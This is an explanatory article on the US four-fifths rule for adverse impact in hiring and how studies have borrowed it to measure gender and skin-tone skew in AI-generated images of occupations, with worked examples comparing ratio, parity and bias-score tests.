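# The four-fifths rule and demographic skew in AI-generated images of occupations

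## The four-fifths rule and AI images of people at work

The four-fifths rule is a guideline in US employment regulation for comparing how often an employer selects applicants from different groups. If a company hires women at less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate at which it hires men, federal agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence that the hiring process works against women. The guideline dates from 1978 and concerns hiring outcomes for real job applicants.

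A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. When a user asks for "a nurse" or "a truck driver", the person in the picture has an apparent gender and a skin colour that the user didn't specify. In their survey of the research, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) report that such requests often produce far more pictures of some groups than of others. Some researchers have used the four-fifths rule to decide when such a skew is too large.

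### The rule in hiring

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination, many employers kept using tests to choose among applicants, and federal agencies gave them differing guidance about those tests. Raghavan and Kim recount in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that four agencies agreed on a common text in 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

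The rule is a single sentence in section 1607.4(D) of the guidelines, in title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 1978). It compares the selection rate for each "race, sex, or ethnic group" with the rate for the group selected most often. Federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest rate as "evidence of adverse impact", and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. Adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact, means a substantially worse outcome for one group from a practice that is neutral on its face. For example, a physical agility test that every applicant must pass is neutral on its face but may screen out many more women than men.

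A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 80 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 48 of the men and 12 of the women.

- Men's selection rate: 48 ÷ 80 = 60%
- Women's selection rate: 12 ÷ 40 = 30%
- Impact ratio: 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

The ratio of 0.5 is below 0.8, so under the rule the result counts as evidence of adverse impact on women. If the men's rate stayed the same, the employer would have needed to hire at least 20 of the 40 women to meet the threshold, since 19 gives a ratio of 0.79 and 20 gives 0.83. The four counts come from the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a document on hiring software, where they describe White and Black applicants taking a personality test scored by an algorithm.

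The rule compares selection rates, so the number of people from each group who end up in the job isn't enough to apply it. The ratio between the rates matters, whether the rates themselves are high or low. Raghavan and Kim describe a selection process that accepts 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. Most applicants in both groups succeed, but the ratio is 0.74, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The comparison group is whichever group has the highest rate, so it may be men in one hiring round and women in the next.

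The guidelines qualify the four-fifths threshold in several ways. A smaller gap may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of women or minority candidates different from the usual one. Two of these four exceptions depend on who applied and why, so an agency applying the guidelines has to know something about the applicants to judge whether to rely on the ratio.

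The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not a legal definition of discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines' reading of civil rights law unconstitutional.

### From a prompt to a count

An audit of generated images usually starts with a neutral prompt, which names an occupation but no gender, race or skin tone (for example, "a nurse" rather than "a male nurse"). Only the user's words determine whether a prompt is neutral. Smith and colleagues describe systems that detect a request for a profession and add a randomly chosen demographic description to it before generating the image. An audit of such a system measures the combined effect of the model and the added words.

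The model's text encoder, a separate network usually trained on huge amounts of material from the internet, converts the prompt into a long list of numbers. Those numbers guide a second network, the generative backbone, which builds the picture. In many models, the backbone works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

A skew can enter at any of these stages. If the encoder places "doctor" close to words for men, the backbone receives a skewed instruction. The backbone can then increase the skew, because training pushes it towards the most probable depiction of an occupation. Seshadri and colleagues (2024), cited in the survey by Smith and colleagues, got about 10% women from the prompt "engineer", although women made up 25% of the training set. Compression can also discard fine detail, and Smith and colleagues warn that it may remove some skin tones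 and facial structures that are rare in the training data.

Pictures of a nurse generated from the same prompt differ by chance. The backbone starts with noise, a grid of random numbers, and turns it into an image over a series of steps. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise. The software will normally produce the same picture again if the model, prompt, settings and seed are all unchanged, but changing the seed produces a different nurse, perhaps of a different apparent sex.

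A single image is poor evidence about a model. A model that shows women in nine out of ten nurse images will still sometimes show a man, and someone who saw only that image would get the wrong idea. The prompt and the model together fix a set of probabilities, and each run with a new seed is one draw from them. The fraction of women in a sample of many runs is an estimate of the fraction the model would produce in the long run. The estimate holds only for that model version, prompt and settings, since changing any of them may change the probabilities.

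The auditor also chooses the sample size. An employer with 40 female applicants cannot add more to the sample, whereas an auditor can generate another thousand images of truck drivers overnight.

A person or software then has to label the figures. In the manual audits that Smith and colleagues survey, researchers look at the pictures and count. Automated audits use software, for example a model that matches images to short descriptions such as "a photo of a woman", or one that answers written questions about a picture. Job applicants can report their own sex and race, but a generated figure has no identity to report, so every label records perceived gender, race or skin tone, meaning how the figure looks to a person or a classifier. The auditor has to choose the categories, perhaps two genders and six skin tones, and decide how to treat a truck driver whose face is in shadow or a picture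 of an empty cab.

Once the images are labelled, the auditor counts how many fall in each category. A group's image share is the fraction of generated images of an occupation that show members of that group. If 90 of 100 pictures of "a nurse" show figures who look like women, women's image share is 90%.

### Nurses and truck drivers, counted twice

The difference between the two kinds of data is easiest to see with matching numbers. Suppose a hospital hires 100 nurses and a trucking company hires 100 drivers, and an auditor generates 100 images for each of the two occupations. The numbers are hypothetical, and the figures in the images match the people whom the employers hired. The employers' records look like this:

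| | Nurses: women | Nurses: men | Truck drivers: women | Truck drivers: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 180 | 20 | 20 | 190 |
| Hires | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The hospital hired half of the women who applied and half of the men. Its impact ratio is 1.0, so there is no evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, although nine in ten of the new nurses are women. The trucking company hired a quarter of the women who applied and half of the men. Its impact ratio is 0.5, well under the 0.8 threshold.

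The auditor's records are shorter:

| | "A nurse": women | "A nurse": men | "A truck driver": women | "A truck driver": men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

This row corresponds to the row of hires. The auditor's table has no row corresponding to applicants, so the auditor can't calculate a selection rate. For women among the truck drivers, the rate would be 5 divided by the number of women who were candidates to appear in the pictures, and the audit doesn't include that number.

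Dividing the smaller count by the larger still gives a ratio, 0.11 for the nurses (10 ÷ 90) and 0.05 for the truck drivers (5 ÷ 95). Using image shares instead of counts gives the same result because both shares are out of the same total of 100. This share ratio, one group's image share divided by another's, resembles an impact ratio because it is also a number between 0 and 1 that can be compared with 0.8.

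Both sets of images fall below the 0.8 threshold and fail. The hospital passed with the best possible score, even though its hires were also 90 women and 10 men. The trucking company failed, but with a ratio of 0.5 rather than 0.05. An auditor who saw only the hires could not have distinguished the two employers as the rule does.

### Why people borrow the rule

The rule is appealing partly because it is simple and already has official backing. Applying it takes four counts and three divisions. The EEOC has called it "practical and easy-to-administer", a way to draw a first inference before gathering more information. People who work on fairness in software have known the four-fifths threshold for years. Developers often cite it as a measure of whether a tool complies with discrimination law, according to Raghavan and Kim, who consider this a mistake even for hiring tools.

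By the time anyone thought of applying it to pictures, computer scientists had also loosened the rule from its setting. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how the field turned a sentence of employment regulation into a general-purpose formula and built it into widely used software toolkits. In words, the formula is:

probability of a good outcome for the minority group ÷ probability of a good outcome for the majority group ≤ 0.8

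A data set that meets this condition "has disparate impact", whatever the data are about. The definition leaves out employment, the enforcement agencies and the word "generally". It also changes the denominator. The regulation compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, while the formula compares the minority's rate with the majority's, on the assumption that the majority always does best. If a hospital hired 25% of its female applicants and 50% of its male ones, and most applicants were women, the formula would give 2.0, which doesn't count as disparate impact, while the original rule would give 0.5, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

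Even this stripped-down version requires knowing each person's group and whether their outcome was good or bad. A hiring file has both, because it includes the people the employer rejected. A folder of generated images has a perceived group label for each figure but no outcomes, because every figure in it is one the model drew and there are no rejected figures to compare them with.

The four-fifths rule's other attraction is that it gives a verdict. An auditor's finding that 5% of generated truck drivers look like women doesn't establish whether 5% is acceptable, and much of the research on image models leaves that question open. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, where researchers name an ideal such as equal numbers of men and women and measure the distance from it, from threshold fairness, where they also state in advance how large a distance they will accept. They found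 target fairness to be among the more common approaches but point to only a few clear examples of threshold fairness. They argue that developers need such decision rules if anyone is to hold a model to a standard.

Agencies chose the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 for comparing the rates at which employers select applicants, and the image table contains no such rates. People who have to decide whether a model is fit for release might still reasonably want to use the rule, because it gives them a ready-made cut-off: a ratio of 0.79 fails, 0.81 passes, and nobody has to defend a number of their own. An auditor can easily apply the same division and threshold to pictures of nurses and truck drivers. It is harder to say what the counts, the denominator, the comparison group and the threshold mean when there are no applicants.

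## How studies have applied the rule to generated images

Researchers at Runway and at TikTok have each applied a four-fifths threshold to the output of image generators. Their tests differ, and some sets of images pass one and fail the other.

### From hiring data to pictures

The formula that computer scientists use for the rule comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They wanted to tell from a data set whether a program that makes decisions could be biased, without having access to the program. For that they needed a definition of disparate impact that a computer could calculate. In symbols, it is:

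Pr(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

C is the outcome, such as "will hire", and X is the person's group, with 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority. The vertical bar means "given", so in a hiring data set the first term is the minority group's selection rate.

Calculating the ratio takes four counts, which Feldman and colleagues label *a* to *d*. The trucking company from the earlier example would fill them in like this:

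| | Women (X = 0) | Men (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not hired | a = 15 | b = 95 |
| Hired | c = 5 | d = 95 |

The women's rate is c ÷ (a + c) and the men's is d ÷ (b + d). The ratio is 0.5, the same as under the original rule, because the majority group here also has the highest rate.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, and that their definition doesn't account for statistical significance. When there are more than two groups, they compare each one separately with the majority group, which they said ignores "zero-sum effects" between groups.

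Software toolkits then spread the threshold further. Watkins and colleagues found that the toolkits they examined had more than 600,000 downloads by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, passes any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, including ratios of error rates. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on which group's rate is the numerator. A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 gets the same range by subtracting the ratio or its reciprocal, whichever is smaller, from 1 and looking for a result below 0.2.

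The rule reached generated images in 2023, when Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, took the definition from Feldman and colleagues and removed the outcome from it. All four authors worked at Runway, a company that develops image and video generators. Their version of "disparate impact" is:

P(female) ÷ P(male)

Each probability is the fraction of generated figures that a classifier labels as female or male. Only the row of hires in the table above would remain, and the ratio would be c ÷ d, or 5 ÷ 95, which is a share ratio rather than an impact ratio. Runway kept the name, the 0.8 threshold and the fixed reference group.

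### Runway's retrained models

Runway's researchers suspected that a model generates mostly male doctors because its training data contains too few images of other doctors, so they tested whether training it on more varied examples would help. They wrote about 89,000 prompts by combining 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with genders, age groups, clothing and locations, had a language model add detail, and generated a picture from each prompt. They then used these pictures to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a relatively small set of examples.

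They fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same pictures, one with captions that named the person's ethnicity and gender and one with captions that left both out.

The researchers generated 3,400 images with each model, using the same 340 neutral prompts and 10 random seeds per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that can answer questions about a picture, labelled the figures by perceived gender and perceived skin tone (light, medium or dark), though it was much less accurate on skin tone than on gender. The researchers pooled the labels from all 340 prompts, so each score describes a model as a whole, not individual occupations. Their target was a ratio of at least 0.8.

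| Model | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 69% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, captions name ethnicity and gender | 47% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, captions leave them out | 61% | 39% | 1.57 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 32% | 68% | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned, captions name ethnicity and gender | 31% | 69% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, captions leave them out | 38% | 62% | 0.61 |

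Fine-tuning changed the smaller model a great deal and the larger one much less. The captions that worked better also differed between the two models, and Esposito and colleagues left the explanation to future research. Only two of the six models reached the rule's threshold of 0.8.

### A test with no upper limit

The model with a ratio of 1.57 passes Runway's test, although only 39% of its figures look like men. It would fail if an auditor compared each group with the highest one, as the federal guideline does. Women would then be the reference group, and dividing the men's share by the women's gives 0.64, which is below 0.8.

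The problem comes from the 2014 formula, which always puts the majority group in the denominator. Runway's version always puts the "stereotypically favored" group there, meaning men or people with lighter skin, even when a model no longer favours them. A model therefore passes if at least 44.4% of the people it generates are women, even if all of them are. A two-sided test, such as the one in Aequitas, would require women's share to be between 44.4% and 55.6%.

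The lack of an upper limit on the ratio also distorts comparisons between models that pass. Runway's headline result is a 97.7% improvement in gender fairness, based on a rise in the ratio from 0.45 to 0.89 for the model with 47% women. By the same arithmetic, the model with 61% women improved by about 249%, even though it is further from an even split. Runway looked at the shares as well as the ratios and called the model with 47% women the more balanced one.

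Commercial generators can also overrepresent women. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, an audit of generated pictures of critical care doctors, reports that 78.3% of the adult critical care physicians in DALL-E 3's images were women, compared with 27.3% of attending physicians in the specialty. Under Runway's formula, DALL-E 3 would pass with a ratio of 3.6, while Midjourney 6.0, with 9.3% women, would fail with a ratio of 0.10. Both models were far from the workforce figure, but the test would detect only Midjourney's underrepresentation of women.

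In a more extreme case from Runway's own skin tone results, Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin only. The resulting model produced 81% dark, 13% light and 6% medium skin tones. The ratio of dark to light was 6.24, nearly eight times the test's threshold of 0.8. The researchers called this "not an ideal outcome" because the light and medium groups had shrunk. Comparing each group with the largest one would have flagged both smaller groups, with ratios of 0.16 for light and 0.07 for medium.

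Shares of images add up to 100%, so one group can gain only if another loses. Feldman and colleagues had set aside such zero-sum effects, but here they determine the result. When the researchers trained on a balanced mix of 35,600 pictures instead, the shares were 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark. The ratio for dark skin was 0.85, which passes, but the ratio for medium skin was only 0.66. None of the models in the paper reached 0.8 for both groups.

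### TikTok's benchmark

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by ten researchers at TikTok, applied the rule on a larger scale. The researchers tested nine image models with 246 prompts, such as "a doctor", "a thief" and "a Harvard student", and generated 100 images for each prompt. The prompts cover six domains where stereotypes are likely to matter, including occupations, wealth, crime and beauty. Classifiers labelled each figure as male or female and assigned its skin tone to one of five groups, from light to dark.

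Jin and colleagues do not cite the 2014 formula. They mention Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 as earlier work from industry, but not as the source of their threshold. Their paper begins with a general definition of fairness, under which every group should have the same acceptance rate, and then allows some slack. Two groups' rates may differ by up to a number ε (epsilon):

|rate of group 1 − rate of group 2| ≤ ε

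If the disadvantaged group's rate has to be "at least within 80%" of the other group's, they write, then ε = 0.2.

This step replaces a ratio with a difference. If an employer hires 10% of the women who apply and 25% of the men, the difference is 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so the employer passes. But the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

The two tests agree only when the higher rate is 100%. Under the four-fifths rule, the largest acceptable gap is a fifth of the higher rate, so it shrinks as the rates fall:

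| Higher rate | Largest gap under the four-fifths rule | Largest gap with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 25% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 19% | 3.8 points | No possible gap fails |

In the last row, an employer could hire 19% of male applicants and no female applicants and still pass the difference test. Every pair of rates that satisfies the four-fifths rule also passes this test, but many pairs that pass it violate the rule.

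A cut-off of 0.2 can be valid, depending on what it is applied to. The AI Fairness 360 formula also uses 0.2, but as the limit for 1 minus the ratio of the two rates. With rates of 10% and 25%, that formula gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which fails because it is above 0.2.

### The bias score

The acceptance rates appear only in the opening definition. To score the models, Jin and colleagues use image shares. They choose an expected share for each group, add up how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, and divide by the largest total that could occur. The result is 0 when every group has exactly its expected share, and 1 when the model is as far from the target as possible. In symbols:

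b = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ |n ÷ N − p|

Here n is the number of images showing a group, N is the total number of images, and p is the group's expected share. Σ sums the differences across all groups, and Z is the largest possible sum. The paper assumes equal expected shares, 50% for each gender and 20% for each of the five skin tones, but allows for shares from official statistics instead.

For the 100 pictures of nurses in the earlier example, women's share is 0.4 above the expected 0.5 and men's is 0.4 below it, so the differences add up to 0.8. Z is 1 because the differences for a set showing only women would be 0.5 each, so the bias score is 0.8. The score for the truck drivers is 0.9. With two genders and equal expected shares, the score always equals the difference between the two image shares.

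The authors say that they "follow the idea of the four-fifth rule" in setting a threshold. A group's share may be up to 20% above or below its expected share, and a fair model should have a bias score below 0.2. For gender, both conditions amount to the same thing, namely that women must make up between 40% and 60% of the figures. (They differ only at exactly 40% and 60%.)

That range is wider than the four-fifths rule would allow if the two groups were compared with each other. The test compares each group with a target, whereas the guideline compares it with another group. If 40% of the figures are women, their share is four-fifths of the 50% target but only two-thirds of the men's 60% share. If the smaller share had to be at least 0.8 times the larger, the bias score could be no higher than 0.11.

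With five skin tones, the two conditions can produce opposite results. A model might produce one skin tone in 5% of its images and each of the other four in 23.75%. The differences from 20% add up to 0.30, and the largest possible total is 1.6, so the bias score is 0.19 and the model passes. The same model fails the condition on individual shares, which requires every skin tone to have between 16% and 24%, because one has only 5%.

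None of this affects the published verdicts, because none of the nine models came close to the threshold:

| Model | Gender bias score | Skin tone bias score |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 0.360 | 0.594 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.584 | 0.507 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.589 | 0.497 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.605 | 0.521 |
| RealisticVision v5.1 | 0.618 | 0.803 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.625 | 0.445 |
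| Openjourney v4 | 0.728 | 0.435 |
| SDXL Lightning | 0.772 | 0.728 |
| RealisticVision v6.0 | 0.871 | 0.806 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that "most" of the models fail the four-fifths criterion, but by the scores in their table, all nine fail on both gender and skin tone. Even DALL-E 3's gender score of 0.360, the lowest in the table, would correspond to a split of 68% to 32% in a single set of images. A stricter threshold of 0.11 would not have changed the results for these models. It would change the result for a model already improved to a score of perhaps 0.15, and developers would most want a reliable result for a model like that.

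The paper also applies the rule to whether a model draws what the user asked for. When a prompt names a group, as in "a female lawyer", at least 80% of the images have to match it. All nine models met this threshold for gender, with errors between 0.2% and 6.8%, but none met it for skin tone. Used this way, the 80% is a minimum for accuracy and involves no comparison between groups. A model could get every request for a male lawyer right but only 65% of an equal number of requests for a female one. Its overall error would be 17.5%, so it would pass, even though its success rate for women would be only 0.65 of its rate for men. The number of requests for each group is known in this part of the benchmark, so the researchers could have compared each group's success rate.

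### One set of images, two verdicts

Auditors who say a model "meets the four-fifths rule" may therefore be using different tests. The next table shows the results of three tests on the same image shares: Runway's ratio, a two-sided ratio (the smaller share divided by the larger) and TikTok's bias score. The 5% and 90% rows are for the truck drivers and nurses from the earlier example, the 47% and 61% rows are for Runway's fine-tuned models, and the other two are hypothetical.

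| Women's share | Runway: women ÷ men, at least 0.8 | Smaller ÷ larger, at least 0.8 | TikTok: bias score below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05, fail | 0.05, fail | 0.90, fail |
| 42% | 0.72, fail | 0.72, fail | 0.16, pass |
| 47% | 0.89, pass | 0.89, pass | 0.06, pass |
| 58% | 1.38, pass | 0.72, fail | 0.16, pass |
| 61% | 1.57, pass | 0.64, fail | 0.22, fail |
| 90% | 9.00, pass | 0.11, fail | 0.80, fail |

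The images of nurses pass Runway's test with a score of 9 because men are the reference group. An auditor could make women the reference group for nursing because the stereotype favours them, but would then have to decide which group the stereotype favours in every other occupation. The two-sided ratio corrects the calculation without requiring that decision, but it still compares shares of images, because there are no applicants from which to calculate selection rates.

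### How common the practice is

Outside these two papers, direct uses of the four-fifths rule on generated images are hard to find. Smith and colleagues reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and named TikTok's benchmark as one of only two clear examples of research with a fixed pass mark. Their reference list doesn't include the Runway paper, so they may have missed others. Still, the audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly use other measures.

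Many studies report the gap, in percentage points, between a group's share of the images and its share of the actual workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) made this comparison for 75 professions. In stereotypically male professions, the share of men in the images was on average about 12 points higher than in US labour statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with official employment figures for 20 occupations. Women are 48% of scientists in those figures but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images. Both results give the size of the gap, so an auditor can interpret them without a threshold.

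Other studies use a significance test to check whether chance alone could plausibly explain a skew. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 images of each of 30 professions from each model and tested whether the numbers of men and women differed significantly from an even split.

Researchers who try to remove bias from models often measure the distance from equal shares. The "deviation ratio" in Azam and Akhtar's *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) takes the group furthest from its equal share and divides that distance by the largest possible distance. With two genders, it gives the same number as TikTok's bias score, 0.8 for the nurses, but the formula has no pass mark. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) matches measures of gender bias to the settings where people use image generators, such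 as police work and education. For counts of perceived gender, it lists differences in proportions and deviations from a target distribution.

The four-fifths threshold is much better established in research on classifiers, programs that sort existing data into categories, than in research on image generators. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) applies it to software that labels faces as male or female, and describes the 0.8 cut-off as "commonly adopted" in evaluations of algorithmic fairness. A classifier of this kind is given a set of existing faces, so researchers know how many belong to each group and can calculate a rate for each.

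The audit that draws most heavily on discrimination law doesn't use the four-fifths threshold either. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea for its prompts from US employment, housing and voting rights cases, where courts have accepted occupations, surnames and places as indirect evidence of race. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts with three models and compared the racial mix with census data.

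Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's actual and expected shares. It equals the fraction of images that would have to show a different group for the two distributions to match. For occupation prompts, the average was 0.31 for Imagen 4 Fast, 0.33 for Flux Schnell and 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The researchers set no limit on how large the distance may be. They consider the definition of an unbiased model a question of values, and leave it to the schools and other institutions that have to choose a model.

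## Why a share of images is not a selection rate

Runway's ratio, the two-sided ratio and TikTok's bias score all use image shares. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its own applicants who were selected, whereas its image share is a fraction of the same total used for every other group. A ratio of 0.8 therefore means something different for images than for hiring.

### One denominator or two

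Let h stand for hires and a for applicants, with w for women and m for men. If men have the higher selection rate, the impact ratio is:

(h_w ÷ a_w) ÷ (h_m ÷ a_m)

Each group's selection rate has its own denominator, so two groups' rates can rise together. An employer with enough vacancies can hire every applicant, which makes both rates 100%.

In the earlier example, the trucking company hired 5 of 20 women and 95 of 190 men. If it hires three more of the women, their selection rate rises from 25% to 40% while the men's rate stays at 50%. The impact ratio is then 0.8, which meets the threshold, although only 8 of the 103 new drivers are women.

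Image shares can't move separately like this. With one figure per image, labelled as either a woman or a man, the two shares (s_w and s_m) add up to 1, so the share ratio depends on a single number:

s_w ÷ s_m = s_w ÷ (1 − s_w)

For this ratio to be at least 0.8, s_w must be at least 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44.4%. The same condition for men caps s_w at 1 ÷ 1.8, or 55.6%. A model that generates 100 images of truck drivers would need to show at least 45 women to pass, whereas the trucking company passed with 8 women among 103 hires.

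The two-sided test on image shares is therefore a parity test. It requires roughly equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, and the 0.8 only sets the tolerance, at 5.6 percentage points either side of 50%. The test also requires roughly equal shares when there are more groups. With five skin tones, each at least 0.8 times as common as the most common one, every share has to lie between 16.7% and 23.8%, a range around the equal share of 20%. An auditor may have good reasons to want equal shares, but those reasons don't come from the four-fifths rule.

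The link between the two ratios shows what the borrowed test assumes. For any employer:

h_w ÷ h_m = impact ratio × (a_w ÷ a_m)

The left-hand side is the share ratio among the people hired. For the trucking company it is 0.5 × (20 ÷ 190), or about 0.05. The share ratio equals the impact ratio only if the same number of women and men applied. Comparing image shares with 0.8 is like judging the trucking company as if half its applicants had been women.

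### Supplying the missing applicants

An auditor could try to repair the test by putting something in the place of the applicants. The usual candidate is a baseline, such as women's share of the people who do the job. If b_w and b_m are the baseline shares of women and men, dividing each image share by its baseline share gives:

(s_w ÷ b_w) ÷ (s_m ÷ b_m)

Rearranging the terms gives (s_w ÷ s_m) ÷ (b_w ÷ b_m). With two groups, s_m is 1 − s_w and b_m is 1 − b_w, so this is the same as:

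[s_w ÷ (1 − s_w)] ÷ [b_w ÷ (1 − b_w)]

A share divided by its complement is the odds, so the whole expression is an odds ratio. It compares the odds that a generated figure looks like a woman with the odds that a person in the baseline is a woman. The baseline-adjusted ratio is this number or its reciprocal, whichever is smaller, so it is the same whichever group comes first.

The formula gives the correct impact ratio when the baseline consists of applicants. Women were 20 of the trucking company's 210 applicants (9.5%) and 5% of its hires. Putting those shares into the formula gives 0.5, which is the company's impact ratio.

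To find which image shares pass, set the odds ratio to 0.8 and then to 1.25 (its reciprocal) and solve for s_w:

| Women's share of the baseline | Women's image shares that pass | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% to 55.6% | 11.1 points |
| 8% | 6.5% to 9.8% | 3.3 points |
| 87% | 84.3% to 89.3% | 5.1 points |

The first row repeats the parity test. The other two rows might suit truck drivers and nurses if women made up 8% and 87% of those workforces. With those baselines, the truck driver images from the earlier example, with 5% women, have a ratio of 0.61, and the nurse images, with 90% women, have a ratio of 0.74. Both sets still fail, but the nurse images score much higher than the 0.11 they got without a baseline.

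### Nobody applies to be drawn

A workforce baseline uses employed truck drivers in place of applicants, but none of them applied to appear in an image. The model generated new faces from noise rather than selecting from real drivers.

For the nurses, women's image share divided by their baseline share is 0.90 ÷ 0.87, or 1.03. This is not a selection rate, because a selection rate cannot exceed 1. It is a relative rate, meaning the group's selection rate divided by the rate for everyone. In hiring, an auditor knows the overall rate and can use it to recover the group's own rate. The trucking company hired 100 of its 210 applicants, or 47.6%, and women's relative rate was 0.525. Multiplying the two gives women's original selection rate of 25%. Images have no overall rate to multiply by, because generating twice as many pictures of truck drivers does not double any real driver's chance of being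 chosen.

The result of the four-fifths test also depends on which hypothetical applicant pool the auditor chooses. If 5% of the truck drivers in the images are women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1.0 for a pool that is 5% women, 0.61 for one that is 8% women and 0.05 for one that is 50% women.

Raghavan and Kim describe a similar problem in recruitment software. A program searches the profiles on a jobs platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool used to calculate selection rates could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only people with suitable qualifications. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm could choose the pool that makes it most likely to pass the four-fifths rule. The program in their example at least chooses from a list of real people, whereas an image model has no such list.

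The baseline-adjusted ratio is still a legitimate way to measure how far the images are from a chosen baseline, provided the auditor can defend that baseline. It compares the demographic make-up of the generated people with that of the baseline group, and US courts use tests other than the four-fifths rule for such comparisons. The 0.8 threshold has no special authority here, and a result below it isn't evidence that the model rejected anyone.

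### Ratios, differences and the choice of outcome

Even with real applicants, two reasonable ways of comparing the same rates can give opposite verdicts. Raghavan and Kim compare a very selective employer with a much less selective one. The last column below uses their figures to compare rejections instead of hires:

| White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Difference | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
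|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 73% | 17 points | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The four-fifths rule flags the first employer and not the second. Measuring the difference in selection rates, or comparing rejection rates, makes the second employer look much worse. Raghavan and Kim say it is "not at all obvious" that the first is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since the first employer's procedure affects far fewer Black applicants.

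*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Each model was given 1,505 photographs of real faces, with questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Some answers count as adverse, such as declining to interview a candidate whom the question describes as qualified, or calling someone sick because of how their face looks. A group's adverse rate is the number of adverse answers about that group divided by all the answers about it, so each group has its own denominator, as with selection rates in hiring.

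The first three columns of numbers below come from the paper. The last is the smaller favourable rate divided by the larger, where a favourable rate is the share of answers that were not adverse.

| Model and comparison | Adverse rates | Difference | Higher ÷ lower adverse rate | Ratio of favourable rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare, Asian and Black | 0.1% and 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 | 0.99 |
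| Qwen3-VL, hiring, women and men | 0.3% and 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring, women and men | 0.8% and 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, healthcare, women and men | 46.2% and 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 | 0.78 |

The four-fifths rule compares favourable outcomes, so it would flag only Llama 3.2. If an auditor compared adverse outcomes instead, with an upper limit of 1.25 on the ratio, all four would fail, with Llama 3.2 closest to passing. If the auditor allowed a difference of up to 20 points, as TikTok's researchers did in their general definition, all four would pass.

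The conflict arises because both groups' favourable rates are close to 100% when adverse answers are rare. The ratio of those rates is then close to 1 even if one group receives adverse answers nine times as often. Ratios of rare outcomes are also unstable. The test set has 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so InternVL3's rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one answer in 1,026. A second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio of 9.0. Khazaie and colleagues did not run significance tests. They recommend reporting differences and ratios together.

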